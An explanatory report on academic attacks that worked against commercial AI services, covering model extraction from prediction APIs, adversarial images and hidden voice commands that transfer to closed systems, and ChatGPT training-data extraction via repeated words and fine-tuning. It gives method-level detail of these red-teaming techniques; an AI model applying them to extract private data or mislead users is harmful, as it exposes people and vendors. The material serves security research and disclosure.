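# Academic attacks that worked on deployed commercial AI systems

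## What counts as an attack on a deployed AI system and how success is checked

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how someone can deliberately make a machine-learning system fail, for instance by making it misread a photograph or reveal its training data. The US standards agency NIST (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024, and noted that researchers have shown many of the attacks only in research settings. A smaller body of work applies such methods to services that companies sell, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers have extracted passages of training text, the internal dimensions of OpenAI models, and the reasoning that commercial models hide from customers. They have also altered pictures to make an assistant describe something that is not there.

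The people who got these results used the systems as customers, sending inputs and reading the outputs. They therefore had to establish exactly what they were attacking and how anyone could know that the attack had worked, both of which are easy in a laboratory.

### The layers of a production system

A production system, meaning an AI service as customers use it, combines a model with an API, filters, tools and an interface. An outsider can see something different at each of these layers.

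The model itself is a very large set of numbers, called weights. A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, the system picks a token, and the process repeats. Vendors keep the weights on their own servers, and many disclose little else about their models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI withheld even the model's size from its technical report on GPT-4.

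A customer's software sends text to the model and gets text back through the API (application programming interface). What else the API returns depends on the vendor and the year. When Carlini and colleagues began their work, OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the top five candidate tokens. It also offered a logit bias, a setting that let the customer add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 chosen tokens. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, ran their experiments on four vendors' models in 2025 and had only prompts and replies, without logits or log-probabilities. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), found that OpenAI and Anthropic send API customers an encrypted copy of the model's hidden reasoning, and that OpenAI also reports how many tokens the reasoning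 took.

Filters are harder to see. Vendors train the model to refuse some requests, and they may also run separate programs that check its inputs and outputs. Both can look the same from outside, as a refusal or an answer that stops short.

Tools let the model search the web, read a company's documents or run commands on a computer. They also let more people attack it, because someone without an account can write a web page that an assistant will later read. If the page hides instructions and the assistant follows them as if they came from its user, the attack is called a prompt injection.

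The interface is the website or app. It often shows less than the API. A ChatGPT user, for example, sees a summary of the model's reasoning and never handles the encrypted copy, but can still time the reply. The interface may also add things. Green concluded that the GPT and Claude models he tested run without a vendor's system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation) when accessed through the API, while the public chat products have one. A result from the API may therefore not hold in the app. A product name also doesn't identify a specific model, because the vendor can replace the model behind it, so careful studies name a snapshot, which is one fixed and dated version.

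### Black-box access, surrogates and transfer

NIST sorts attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and uses the same interfaces as ordinary users. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge and might know the architecture but not the weights. Nearly everyone who attacks a commercial service has black-box access, so they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights or the code.

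The term "black-box" covers attackers who use different kinds of information. Carlini and colleagues assumed that the API leaks nothing except its answer, and they explicitly ruled out learning anything from timing. Green measured response times and found a usable signal in them. Timing is a side channel, meaning it carries information separate from the content of the output, so a system that resists one black-box attacker may still leak information to another.

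Some attacks need more than black-box access to prepare. An attacker may want to alter a photograph so that a model misreads it while a person notices little or nothing (an adversarial example). This is much easier if the attacker can calculate how each small change in the pixels affects the model's internal response, which requires access to the model's internals. An attacker without that access can prepare the picture on a surrogate model, whose internals are open to inspection, and then submit it to the closed model. If the closed model also misreads the picture, the attack is said to transfer.

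Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used several public CLIP models, which represent pictures and phrases as points in a shared numerical space. They adjusted photographs until the CLIP models placed them close to a picture or phrase they had chosen. Commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI often misread the photographs as intended, even though the team had never seen those models' weights.

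To explain why an attack developed on one model can transfer to another, NIST cites findings that separately trained models draw partly overlapping boundaries between categories. According to Zhang and colleagues, pictures that change what a model perceives transfer fairly consistently because different models share low-level visual representations, but pictures optimized to make a model break its rules or obey hidden instructions transfer unreliably.

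### Vulnerability and exploit

In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw that someone could attack, and an exploit is a particular attack that uses it. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to recite training text by asking it to repeat one word forever. They explained the difference between a vulnerability and an exploit with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A website has a vulnerability if it builds its database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types as a username. A visitor who types a fragment of database code that deletes a table has used an exploit. The site's owner can install a firewall that blocks any request containing the words "drop table". This stops that visitor, but the site still pastes usernames into commands, and there are other ways to phrase the deletion.

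The researchers identified two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT. The model had memorized specific passages of training text in its weights, and unusual prompts could make it depart from its trained conversational behaviour. The repeated word was only the exploit, so a filter against repeated words would block it without fixing either vulnerability.

An exploit that no longer works is therefore poor evidence that the system has been repaired. Someone who tries a published prompt a year later and gets a refusal learns that the prompt no longer works, but little about what the model's weights still contain.

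### Which attacks count

In this report, an academic attack on a deployed system uses a method from research against a live commercial service. It must either obtain something the vendor meant to withhold or make the service act for someone other than its user.

An attack must use a research method, so ordinary fraud doesn't count. NIST reports that ID.me, a face-recognition service for identity checks, detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or held up pictures and videos of someone else to claim unemployment benefits. The attack must also target a live service, which excludes experiments on downloadable models, even when researchers use them to prepare for attacks on live ones. An attack counts whether or not the company gave permission. OpenAI agreed in advance to let Carlini and colleagues attack its models, but the attack still counts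 because paying customers were using those models.

Zhang and colleagues give a clear example of a system acting for someone other than the user. They altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, so that ChatGPT mistook it for a prenatal supplement and said it was generally safe in pregnancy. A user who asked in good faith whether the drug was safe in pregnancy would get an answer that served whoever had altered the picture.

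A July 2026 break-in falls outside the definition, although CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) presents it as an attack on ChatGPT. In *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob of the security company Hacktron AI describe how they chained two flaws to break in.

OpenAI ran its community forum on Discourse software and let people log in with their OpenAI accounts. Discourse passed uploaded HEIC images to a converter that used the libheif decoding library. The installed copy of libheif lacked security fixes that its developers had already made, so a malformed image could corrupt the server's memory and let the sender run commands there. The team found this flaw with the help of Claude Opus 4.8. A second flaw, a misconfiguration in OpenAI's sign-on system, let someone who controlled the forum take over the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of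 people who logged in there, including several OpenAI employees. The team could reach OpenAI's internal code through an employee's account on Codex, the company's coding agent.

The team got into the forum between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC on 25 July. That afternoon they used an employee's Codex to open a harmless pull request (a proposed code change) in OpenAI's main internal repository, then stopped. OpenAI confirmed a fix at 22:49, about 14 hours after the team's first report. On 1 September it paid a $6,500 bounty, adding that its bounty programme excluded testing against the forum and that the award recognized only the flaw on OpenAI's own side.

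No step in this attack chain depended on how a language model behaves. The same people could have broken into a bank that had the same forum software and the same sign-on mistake. NIST draws the same boundary, leaving attacks on the platforms that host AI to traditional cybersecurity.

The line between attacks on AI systems and conventional security work is sometimes blurry. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) recovered hidden reasoning by exploiting a weakness in how vendors handle encrypted data, which resembles conventional security work. It still counts as an attack on an AI system because a language model did the decoding, by copying out text it was supposed to keep hidden.

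### Proving success on a system nobody outside can open

The Hacktron team could prove its break-in by citing pull request 1186742, which OpenAI could look up. A researcher who thinks a chatbot has recited its training data has only its output as evidence, and language models produce convincing text about anything, including themselves. Green had this problem when he looked for system prompts through the API. The models' replies indicated that they had system prompts, and when he pressed, they produced plausible ones. As far as he could tell, none of it was real.

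When an attack aims to extract text, researchers can compare the output with text they already have. Ahmed and colleagues compared the models' output with the published book and counted only long passages that matched word for word or nearly so, because short phrases can match by chance. The researchers who attacked ChatGPT did much the same with a large collection of web pages. Matching finds only text that the researchers have a copy of, so the totals are minimums.

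When an attack recovers a number, the vendor can confirm whether it is right. Carlini and colleagues calculated the hidden dimension of five OpenAI models, which is the length of the internal vector from which a model computes its logits. They had tested the calculation on six open models of known size, and it was exact or off by one for five of them. OpenAI then confirmed the results for its own models. This is about as strong as outside evidence gets, but it depends on the vendor's willingness to cooperate. At OpenAI's request, the paper omits the hidden dimension of the two GPT-3.5 models, so readers have to trust the researchers and OpenAI on those results.

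When data is encrypted, researchers need replay tests, in which they send a block back to the service in a new setting and watch what happens. Green found that the service returned an error for altered blocks but accepted unaltered ones, even in a different customer's account. Acceptance suggested that the service had decrypted the block but did not show that the model had read it. A number from the reasoning in one session also appeared in the answer of another session that had never received it in readable form, which was better evidence that the model had read the block.

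Panfilov and colleagues recovered whole reasoning texts but had no originals to compare them to, so they mainly checked length. On 120 programming problems, the token count of the recovered text mostly stayed close to the count the API reported for the hidden reasoning. They concede that this cannot guarantee an exact copy. The check mainly rules out summaries and gross invention.

Side-channel attacks need statistical measurement, because any one reply may be slow for reasons unrelated to the secret. Green planted an eight-bit secret in a model's instructions and arranged for the model to reason at length when a given bit was 1 and briefly when it was 0. He ran ten trials for each bit. Because he had planted the secret himself, he could check his readings against it, which an attacker seeking someone else's secret could not do.

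A single screenshot of a system misreading an altered image could be luck, so controlled trials fix the inputs, define success, repeat the queries and report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that met the goal. The rate means little unless the goal is stated. Zhang and colleagues made 90 pictures by altering photographs of ten celebrities so that each picture would pass for another celebrity in the group. For these pictures, the attack success rate against Grok 4.2 was 95.6% if success meant that it failed to name the real person, but only 54.4% if success meant that it named the person the researchers had chosen.

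The remaining way to check success is a working demonstration. The Hacktron pull request is a clear example, although the break-in itself is outside the scope of this report. Demonstrations suit attacks on assistants that use tools, because success leaves a clear result, such as a sent message or a changed file. They prove that an attack can work but don't measure how often it does.

Most of these researchers also practise coordinated disclosure, telling the vendor privately and waiting a set time, often 90 days, before publishing. Ahmed and colleagues notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on 9 September 2025 and withheld their findings until the waiting period ended on 9 December. A newly published paper may therefore describe a service as it was several months earlier.

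## Query experiments on commercial prediction services, 2016 to 2020

By 2016 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller company, BigML, were selling machine learning as a web service. A customer uploaded a table of data, and the service trained a model on it and returned predictions for new cases the customer sent. Google and BigML also let customers charge other people to use their models, and Google set a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 predictions. This business depends on buyers being unable to work out the model from its predictions, and the first academic attacks on paid AI services tested whether they could.

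### Solving for a model's parameters

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that a customer could often reconstruct a whole model from a few hundred or a few thousand of its predictions.

Their simplest case is logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions. The model multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant b (the intercept). It then converts the total into a probability p between 0 and 1. If x is the list of inputs and w the list of weights, then p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)). Anyone who receives p can undo the conversion with a natural logarithm:

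log(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b

This is a linear equation in the unknown weights and intercept. There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough, as long as no query's equation follows from the others.

Suppose a model has two inputs, and an attacker sends it three queries:

| Input sent | Probability returned | log(p/(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.2689 | −1.0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.7311 | 1.0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1824 | −1.5 |

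In the first query both weights drop out, so b = −1. The second gives w₁ − 1 = 1, so w₁ = 2. The third gives w₂ − 1 = −1.5, so w₂ = −0.5. The attacker can now work out the service's answer to any further query without paying. For the input (1, 2) the total is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so the probability is 0.5.

The method needs precise probabilities, which the services supplied, with Amazon's given to 16 significant digits. In local tests, rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one using only the predicted category.

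On Amazon's service, the team used 650 queries to copy a model that recognizes handwritten digits. This took 70 seconds and cost 7 cents. The model had 64 weights and an intercept for each of its ten categories, so the number of queries equaled the number of unknowns. The copy agreed with the original on every input the team tested.

BigML sold access to decision trees, which sort cases through a chain of questions, so an attacker can't copy them by solving equations. But most end points of a tree returned a distinctive confidence value, which the team used to identify them. The team varied one input at a time and noted when the value changed. With 1,150 queries, they rebuilt a credit-scoring tree exactly.

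The researchers could check these results without relying on the vendors, by comparing each copy with the original on fresh inputs. But they had trained the target models themselves, in their own accounts and on public data. The models were also small. The largest neural network in their local tests had 2,225 parameters, and copying it almost perfectly took 11,125 queries. Carlini and colleagues later also treated a language model's output scores as equations, though they recovered only its final layer.

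### Surrogates and transfer

An attacker who only wants a model to make mistakes doesn't need an exact copy. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, got by with rough surrogates. They uploaded MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, to Amazon, Google and a deep-learning service called MetaMind. Each service trained a digit reader and gave the team black-box access to it. The attack used only the predicted digit and went as follows:

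1. Collect about 100 images of digits and ask the service to label them.
2. Train a surrogate on those labels.
3. Use the surrogate to calculate which pixel changes most affect its answer, and make a new version of each image by stepping in that direction.
4. Ask the service to label the new images, retrain the surrogate, and repeat.

Each round doubles the collection, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds. The new images fall where the surrogate's output is changing, so querying them helps locate the boundaries between digits, though the surrogate can remain only moderately accurate at classifying them.

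The team then altered 10,000 test digits, shifting each pixel by up to 30% of the range from black to white, in whichever direction increased the surrogate's error. MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them. Using surrogates built from 800 queries each, the team got Amazon's model to misclassify 96.19% and Google's 88.94%. The three models misclassified only 5% to 8% of unaltered digits. One surrogate started from 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad. It classified only 67% of test digits correctly, but MetaMind still misclassified 78.72% of the images altered using it.

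The services had chosen the type of model and hidden most of its details, so the experiments tested whether attacks would transfer to an unknown model. A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), reported that neural networks and logistic regression could both substitute for every kind of model tested except decision trees. But the task was easy. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that the attackers had controlled both the training and test data, and that MNIST is a small problem. Any wrong digit also counted as a success.

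Liu and colleagues attacked Clarifai's commercial image-labelling service without knowing its model, training data or full list of labels. They used public models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as surrogates instead of querying the service to build one. They also tried the harder task of making the service report a label they had chosen.

When the team altered a picture so that one public model would give a label they had chosen, another public model gave that label at most 4% of the time. So they altered each picture using four models at once, raising the average probability that the four gave to the chosen label. They reasoned that a picture that fools several models is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. A fifth model, left out of this process, gave the chosen label 11% to 46% of the time, depending on which model was left out.

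The researchers sent Clarifai 200 pictures altered to get a chosen label, 100 prepared on one model and 100 prepared on four. Clarifai gave irrelevant labels to 57% of the first set and 76% of the second. It gave labels close to the chosen one to 2% of the first set and 18% of the second. For example, it labeled a dog sled altered to pass for a rose hip as "cherry", "branch" and "fruit". The researchers judged closeness themselves because Clarifai's labels didn't match ImageNet's. The second set was also more heavily altered, which may explain part of the rise from 57% to 76%. Heavier alteration is less likely to explain the rise from 2% to 18%, since it alone had not helped chosen labels transfer between the public models. Zhang and colleagues still prepared pictures on several public models at once when they attacked current assistants.

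### Estimating gradients from queries

Even when the attack used four surrogate models, most of the pictures sent to Clarifai did not receive the chosen label. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked the target model directly, without surrogates, in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*.

Outside attackers had to estimate the gradient, which is how much a small change in each pixel would affect a label's score. They could raise and lower every colour value slightly and query the score each time, but this takes 536,406 queries for a 299-by-299-pixel colour image and gives the gradient for only one step of the attack.

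Ilyas and colleagues used random noise. Add a faint random pattern to the picture and ask for its "dog" score, then subtract the same pattern and ask again. If adding it gave the higher score, the picture should move a little towards the pattern, and otherwise away from it. Averaging over many patterns gives a usable estimate:

gradient ≈ (1/(σn)) × the sum of δᵢ · F(x + σδᵢ)

Here F is the score, x the picture, σ the strength of the noise, and the n patterns δᵢ come in opposite pairs.

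The commercial target was Google Cloud Vision, which labels pictures using a model that Google had trained on its own data. The service returned scores only for labels it thought likely, so a photograph of skiers received no "dog" score that the researchers could try to raise. They therefore started with a photograph of a dog and changed it step by step to look like the skiers, keeping "dog" among the returned labels throughout. The final picture looked like the skiers, but Cloud Vision labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%.

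That is the only Cloud Vision result in the paper, and it comes without a success rate or a query count. The statistics come from a public model on which the team imposed similar restrictions:

| What the attacker sees | Success rate | Median queries per picture |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

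Each pixel in the Cloud Vision picture could also shift twice as far as in these tests, which made the attack easier. In an earlier version of the paper, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) called the Cloud Vision attack the first targeted attack on a commercially deployed system. That is true only if the Clarifai pictures are excluded because the labels they received were only close to the target labels.

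### Voice assistants and translation services

Speech was harder to attack than images. In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) tried to hide spoken commands in songs. They first trained a surrogate model on about 5,100 queries to Google's speech service, but only one of the four commands they tried worked. They then combined a surrogate built from about 1,500 queries with a more advanced open-source speech model unrelated to the target, and altered each song using the two models in turn.

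The experiment tested ten commands per device, including "Echo, open my door", embedded in songs played from nearby speakers. A command counted as successful if the device carried it out twice in up to 30 plays. By that measure, all ten commands worked on Google Assistant, Microsoft Cortana and Amazon Echo, and nine worked on Google Home. The longest reported distance between speaker and device was two metres.

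In a listening study, no participant could identify a command on first hearing. The researchers caution on their demonstration page, also called *Devil's Whisper*, that the commands become easier to hear once a listener knows what they are. Some of the songs also worked on Apple's Siri in January 2019 but stopped working in July.

These tests came closer to real harm than the image experiments, because a device that receives a false command may act on it. But the researchers used their own equipment, and the tests don't show how often a song on the radio would trigger a stranger's speaker.

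*Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (Wallace, Stern and Song, 2020) described copying vendors' own products, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had copied models they had trained themselves. Wallace and colleagues put about 4.5 million English sentences through the translation services of Google, Bing and Systran, and trained a model on each set of German translations. On a standard test, each copy came within 0.6 points of its original on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. They estimated that the data would cost $12,803 through Google's paid API, or about $10 by automating a free demonstration page, excluding the cost of training.

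They then used the copies as surrogates to design attacks on the real services. In one example, they changed "100°F" to "102°F" in an English cry for help, and Google's German translation gave the temperature as 22°C. In a test on 200 sentences, they tried to turn one word of the translation into its opposite. This worked on the copies for 77% to 87.5% of sentences, but only 12% to 23% of those successes carried over to the real services. Overall, the attack worked on about one sentence in five for Google and one in ten for Bing. Attacks designed on a surrogate trained only on public translations carried over to Google about half as often as those designed on the copy, so imitating the target helped.

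### The criticism that the attacks had little practical consequence

Some of the contemporary criticism came from researchers developing new attacks. Ilyas and colleagues objected that earlier methods needed millions of queries to make a large image classifier give a chosen label, which was impractical on services that were slow, limited the rate of queries and charged for each one. A year later, *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) made a similar criticism of their work, reporting that their Cloud Vision example, a picture of skiers labelled as a dog, took roughly 20,000 queries. At the $2.40 per 1,000 queries that Clarifai then charged, Ilyas and colleagues' attack using only the top label would have cost about $6,500 per picture.

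*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 surrogate models and an average of 2.9 queries per picture to change Cloud Vision's top label for 91 of 100 pictures. Any change of top label counted, which is an easier goal than forcing a specific label such as "dog". The queries cost almost nothing, so the earlier objection about cost no longer held.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) later objected that only a handful of companies could train a substitute for GPT-3, and that those companies would be easy to trace. This is a good argument against copying an entire large model, but a much weaker one against Liu and colleagues' approach, which relies on existing public models.

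The criticism is strongest on harm, because none of these experiments recorded an injured customer or a vendor that had lost money. Wallace and colleagues kept their examples "somewhat ludicrous" to avoid exposing real failures. In the most serious incident they cite, which involved no attacker, Facebook's software mistranslated a man's Arabic post meaning "good morning" as "attack them", and he was arrested. The experiments showed that outsiders could copy or mislead commercial models, but gave little evidence that anyone had a reason to do so.

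Little is on record about how the vendors assessed these attacks. Tramèr and colleagues notified the affected services in February 2016, and Papernot and colleagues notified all three services they had attacked. Wallace and colleagues sent their findings and a proposed defence to Google, Bing and Systran. None of the three papers reports a reply, and Chen and colleagues were still waiting for answers when they published.

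## Training text recovered from ChatGPT by matching its output to the web

By 2021 researchers had recovered about 600 memorized passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model they had downloaded, and confirmed them by searching Google by hand. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered training text from ChatGPT, whose training data OpenAI keeps secret. They had to get past the model's chat training and check far more output than anyone could search for by hand.

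### Why the standard test found almost nothing

In the standard test for memorization, researchers give a model a random five-token string from Wikipedia, let it continue, and count how much of the output also appears in known training text. Nasr and colleagues ran this test on a range of downloadable models. Between 0.03% and 1.4% of the tokens those models produced belonged to copied passages at least 50 tokens long. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model that follows instructions but was not trained for conversation, reached 0.85%. ChatGPT, tested as GPT-3.5 Turbo through the API, reached 0.02% over 50 million tokens.

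This test can miss text that ChatGPT has memorized, so the result doesn't establish that it memorized very little. The service formats the user's input as one turn of a conversation, and the model starts writing only after a marker that opens its own turn. It therefore replies to a passage from Wikipedia, while an ordinary language model would continue it. Vendors also train chat models to behave as people prefer, a process usually called alignment, and this can include declining to recite text. When the team asked ChatGPT to continue a sentence about the number of BBC staff, it answered that the information was incomplete, although it had memorized the passage.

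The team could not show that ChatGPT had memorized the text until their attack had worked. They took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered from ChatGPT, gave the model everything except the last 50 tokens, and asked for the rest. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of the passages exactly, while GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, given the same openings, completed 75%. The two models probably differed in their later training, so the passages most likely came from the earlier training the models shared, and chat training hid them without erasing them.

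Later work on an open model supports the same conclusion. Meta publishes the weights of Llama 3.1 405B from before and after chat training. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that the model readily recites books before chat training and hardly does afterward, but that a little further training restores most of the recitation.

### Repeating one word without end

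Milad Nasr found the attack by accident in July 2023. ChatGPT sometimes behaved oddly when a prompt contained the word "poem" several times in a row. He and his colleagues then asked it to repeat a single word forever. ChatGPT would repeat the word several hundred times and then switch to unrelated text, a change they call divergence. Most of the unrelated text was nonsense, but some was training data, including a person's email signature with their contact details.

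According to the web post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the team took almost three weeks to compare the odd text with a public training collection and find long matches. Other people noticed the same behaviour in early August but also failed to realize that ChatGPT was reciting training text.

Asking ChatGPT to repeat "company" produced training text 164 times as often as asking it to repeat "know". In the team's tests, only single-token words worked. With words of more than one token, ChatGPT either kept repeating correctly or declined. But Breitenbach and Wood (2024), in *Bye Bye Bye*, later recovered training text from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with repeated two-token phrases.

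### Checking the output against nine terabytes of text

The team matched ChatGPT's output against text from four public collections made for training language models: The Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma. After they merged the collections and removed duplicate documents, they had nine terabytes of text, most of it from the web.

Reading through nine terabytes for every output would take far too long, so the team built a suffix array, an index that can find any passage wherever it starts. A suffix is everything from some point in a text to its end. The word "banana" has six suffixes, and the index lists them in alphabetical order along with where each begins:

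| Order | Suffix | Starts at letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 6 |
| 2 | ana | 4 |
| 3 | anana | 2 |
| 4 | banana | 1 |
| 5 | na | 5 |
| 6 | nana | 3 |

Any string inside "banana" is the beginning of one of these suffixes, so finding it works like looking up a word in a dictionary. A search for "nan" starts near the middle, at "banana". Since "nan" comes later in the alphabet, this rules out the first four entries. It also comes after "na", which leaves "nana". That entry begins with "nan", so there is a match starting at the third letter of "banana". A search for "nab" would end at the same entry and fail, which proves that "nab" is not in the word.

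Each comparison removes about half of the remaining entries, so searching a text with a trillion starting points takes only about 40 comparisons. The computer stores only the starting positions, in sorted order, and reads the suffixes from the text. The positions alone took up 45 terabytes for the team's corpus. The team split the index into 32 parts, loaded one part into memory at a time, and needed three weeks on one large machine to build the index and run every search in the study.

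Nasr and colleagues counted a passage as memorized only if at least 50 consecutive tokens, or about 38 words, matched web text exactly. If a writer had only four equally likely choices at each token, the probability of producing one particular run of 50 would be 1 in 4⁵⁰, or roughly 1 in 10³⁰. Even with a few trillion places to find a match, one would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

Real writing is repetitive, so the team measured how long a chance match could be. They looked for overlaps between the collections and news articles written after the collections were made. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens. To be safe, they doubled that figure and set the minimum match at 50 tokens. They also excluded matches with little variety, such as lists of numbers.

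Some of the output that matched text on the web is still weak evidence of memorization on its own. ChatGPT produced alphabetical lists of countries and sequences of dates, which a model might be able to produce without having memorized any one page. It also produced a bitcoin address and web addresses containing long random codes, which it could not have guessed.

The method misses a good deal of training text. When the team searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them online, compared with 70 in their own corpus. The hand search accepted near matches, which may explain part of the gap. But the team had estimated that doubling the corpus would add only about 20% more matches, based on how the number of matches grew with its size. That estimate assumed that new text would resemble the old, and the hand search suggests that ChatGPT's training data included sources unlike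 the four collections in the corpus.

The team used the corpus to identify which outputs were recited training text, and an ordinary attacker would need another way to do this. The team tried one that compares how predictable each output is to a language model with how far a standard compression program can shrink it. They describe this method as highly accurate. But its reported precision, just over 30% when checked by web search, is about the same as the share of recited text in the hand-checked sample as a whole, so the score doesn't appear to have helped much.

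### What the attack recovered

For $200 in API fees, the team recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorized passages. The extended version of the paper, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), puts the count at 27,171. Some of the passages overlap, and the same text about the silent-film actor Harry Carey appears in four of the 100 longest. The longest passage, a website's terms of service, ran to more than 4,000 characters. Others included the whole of "The Raven", paragraphs from novels, and the abstract of a *Nature* paper.

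ChatGPT emitted training text about 150 times as often under this attack as under the standard test. The standard test gave 0.02%, so the attack rate was about 3%, roughly three times that of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. The team's web post reports over 5% for the attack's strongest configuration. Both figures can be right if the lower one is an average over many words used in the attack, some of which hardly worked.

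The team searched 15,000 outputs for personal data, using search patterns and a language model to find phone and fax numbers, email and postal addresses, social media handles, web addresses, names and birthdays. They then checked each find against the corpus and found memorized personal information in 16.9% of the outputs. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal information, 85.8% contained real details and the rest contained invented ones. The category is broad, and the outputs identified dozens of people. In the 2025 version, an automated detector that looked only for phone numbers and email addresses flagged 9.5% of outputs.

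The check works only on text in the web corpus, so all the personal data that the team confirmed was already public. This limits the harm from those passages, but it also means the experiment couldn't detect a leak of private text.

### The estimate of a gigabyte

The team spent $200 and recovered several megabytes of training text. They estimated that an attacker with a larger budget could extract about a gigabyte. This figure is much less certain than the others because it depends on a guess about how many memorized passages ChatGPT had not yet produced.

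Researchers can estimate how much text a model has memorized the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Ecologists might catch and mark 100 fish, return them, and later catch 50. If 10 of the 50 have marks, the estimate is 100 × 50 / 10 = 500 fish. This assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. Language models produce some memorized passages much more often than others, so the same passages keep reappearing and the estimate is too low.

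Good–Turing estimation works better when some passages are more likely to appear than others. In its simplest form, it estimates the chance that the next passage will be new by dividing the number of passages seen exactly once by the total number seen, including repeats. More than 93% of the passages recovered from ChatGPT had appeared just once, which suggests that many more remained. The team used this method to simulate further queries and estimated that at least 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences could be recovered.

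The researchers then cautioned that the result was likely "an exceptionally poor estimate". When they tried the same method on GPT-Neo 6B, an open model from which they could draw as much text as they liked, it became accurate only after about 500 million extracted examples. They had less than a thousandth as many from ChatGPT.

The gigabyte estimate comes from a cruder comparison with GPT-Neo 6B. ChatGPT was producing new memorized sequences faster than any open model in the study. If that rate fell the way GPT-Neo 6B's had, the total would reach hundreds of millions of sequences. These 50-token sequences overlap heavily (a 60-token passage contains 11 of them), so together they come to about a gigabyte of text.

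Nobody knows whether ChatGPT's output would have followed that curve. In the team's own data, another open model, Pythia 1.4B, at first yielded new passages faster than GPT-Neo 6B but fell behind as the querying went on, so the early rate is a poor guide to the total. The team expected the real figure to be higher than a gigabyte, and it may have been, but no one collected the text to find out. At the rate they were paying, collecting it would have cost tens of thousands of dollars even if new passages had never become scarcer.

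### Fine-tuning the model to continue text

The 2025 paper adds a second attack, which uses OpenAI's fine-tuning service instead of repetition. The service lets customers train a model further on their own examples. The team uploaded 1,000 examples, each with the first four to six tokens of a document as the user's message and the full document as the ideal reply. Training on these teaches the model to continue text again, as it did before it became a chatbot. The fine-tuning cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4, for which OpenAI gave the researchers limited special access.

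They made one set of examples from The Pile and another from passages that the repetition attack had recovered. Then they ran the standard Wikipedia test with 1,000 prompts:

| Model | Output tokens in copied passages | Replies with a copied passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 as sold | 0.08% | 0.29% |
| GPT-3.5 tuned on The Pile | 4.27% | 10.23% |
| GPT-3.5 tuned on recovered text | 16.87% | 23.73% |
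| GPT-4 as sold | 0.60% | 0.97% |
| GPT-4 tuned on The Pile | 4.8% | 11.49% |
| GPT-4 tuned on recovered text | 11.35% | 20.46% |

Nasr and colleagues checked every 50-token run in the output of the models tuned on recovered text to see whether the models were repeating their tuning data. GPT-3.5 repeated none of it. GPT-4 repeated 94 runs out of 195,382, all of them gibberish lists of letter pairs. The recited text must therefore have been in the models before tuning.

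Fine-tuning also let the team ask for a particular document, which the repetition attack couldn't do. The team gave a tuned GPT-3.5 the openings of passages that were known to be memorized and were not in the tuning data. It reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in more than 75% of cases. For excerpts from published books, GPT-3.5 did this about 4% of the time and GPT-4 about 6%. The book figures are low estimates because the team didn't know which of the books OpenAI had used.

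The researchers also tried *New York Times* articles that the newspaper had cited in its lawsuit against OpenAI. Given the headline and first 400 characters, a fine-tuned GPT-4 could reconstruct parts of several articles. GPT-3.5 began reproducing these articles but stopped after a few tokens, apparently because a separate filter detected the text. The fine-tuned GPT-4 had no such filter. The attack worked less often on randomly chosen *Times* articles from the same period.

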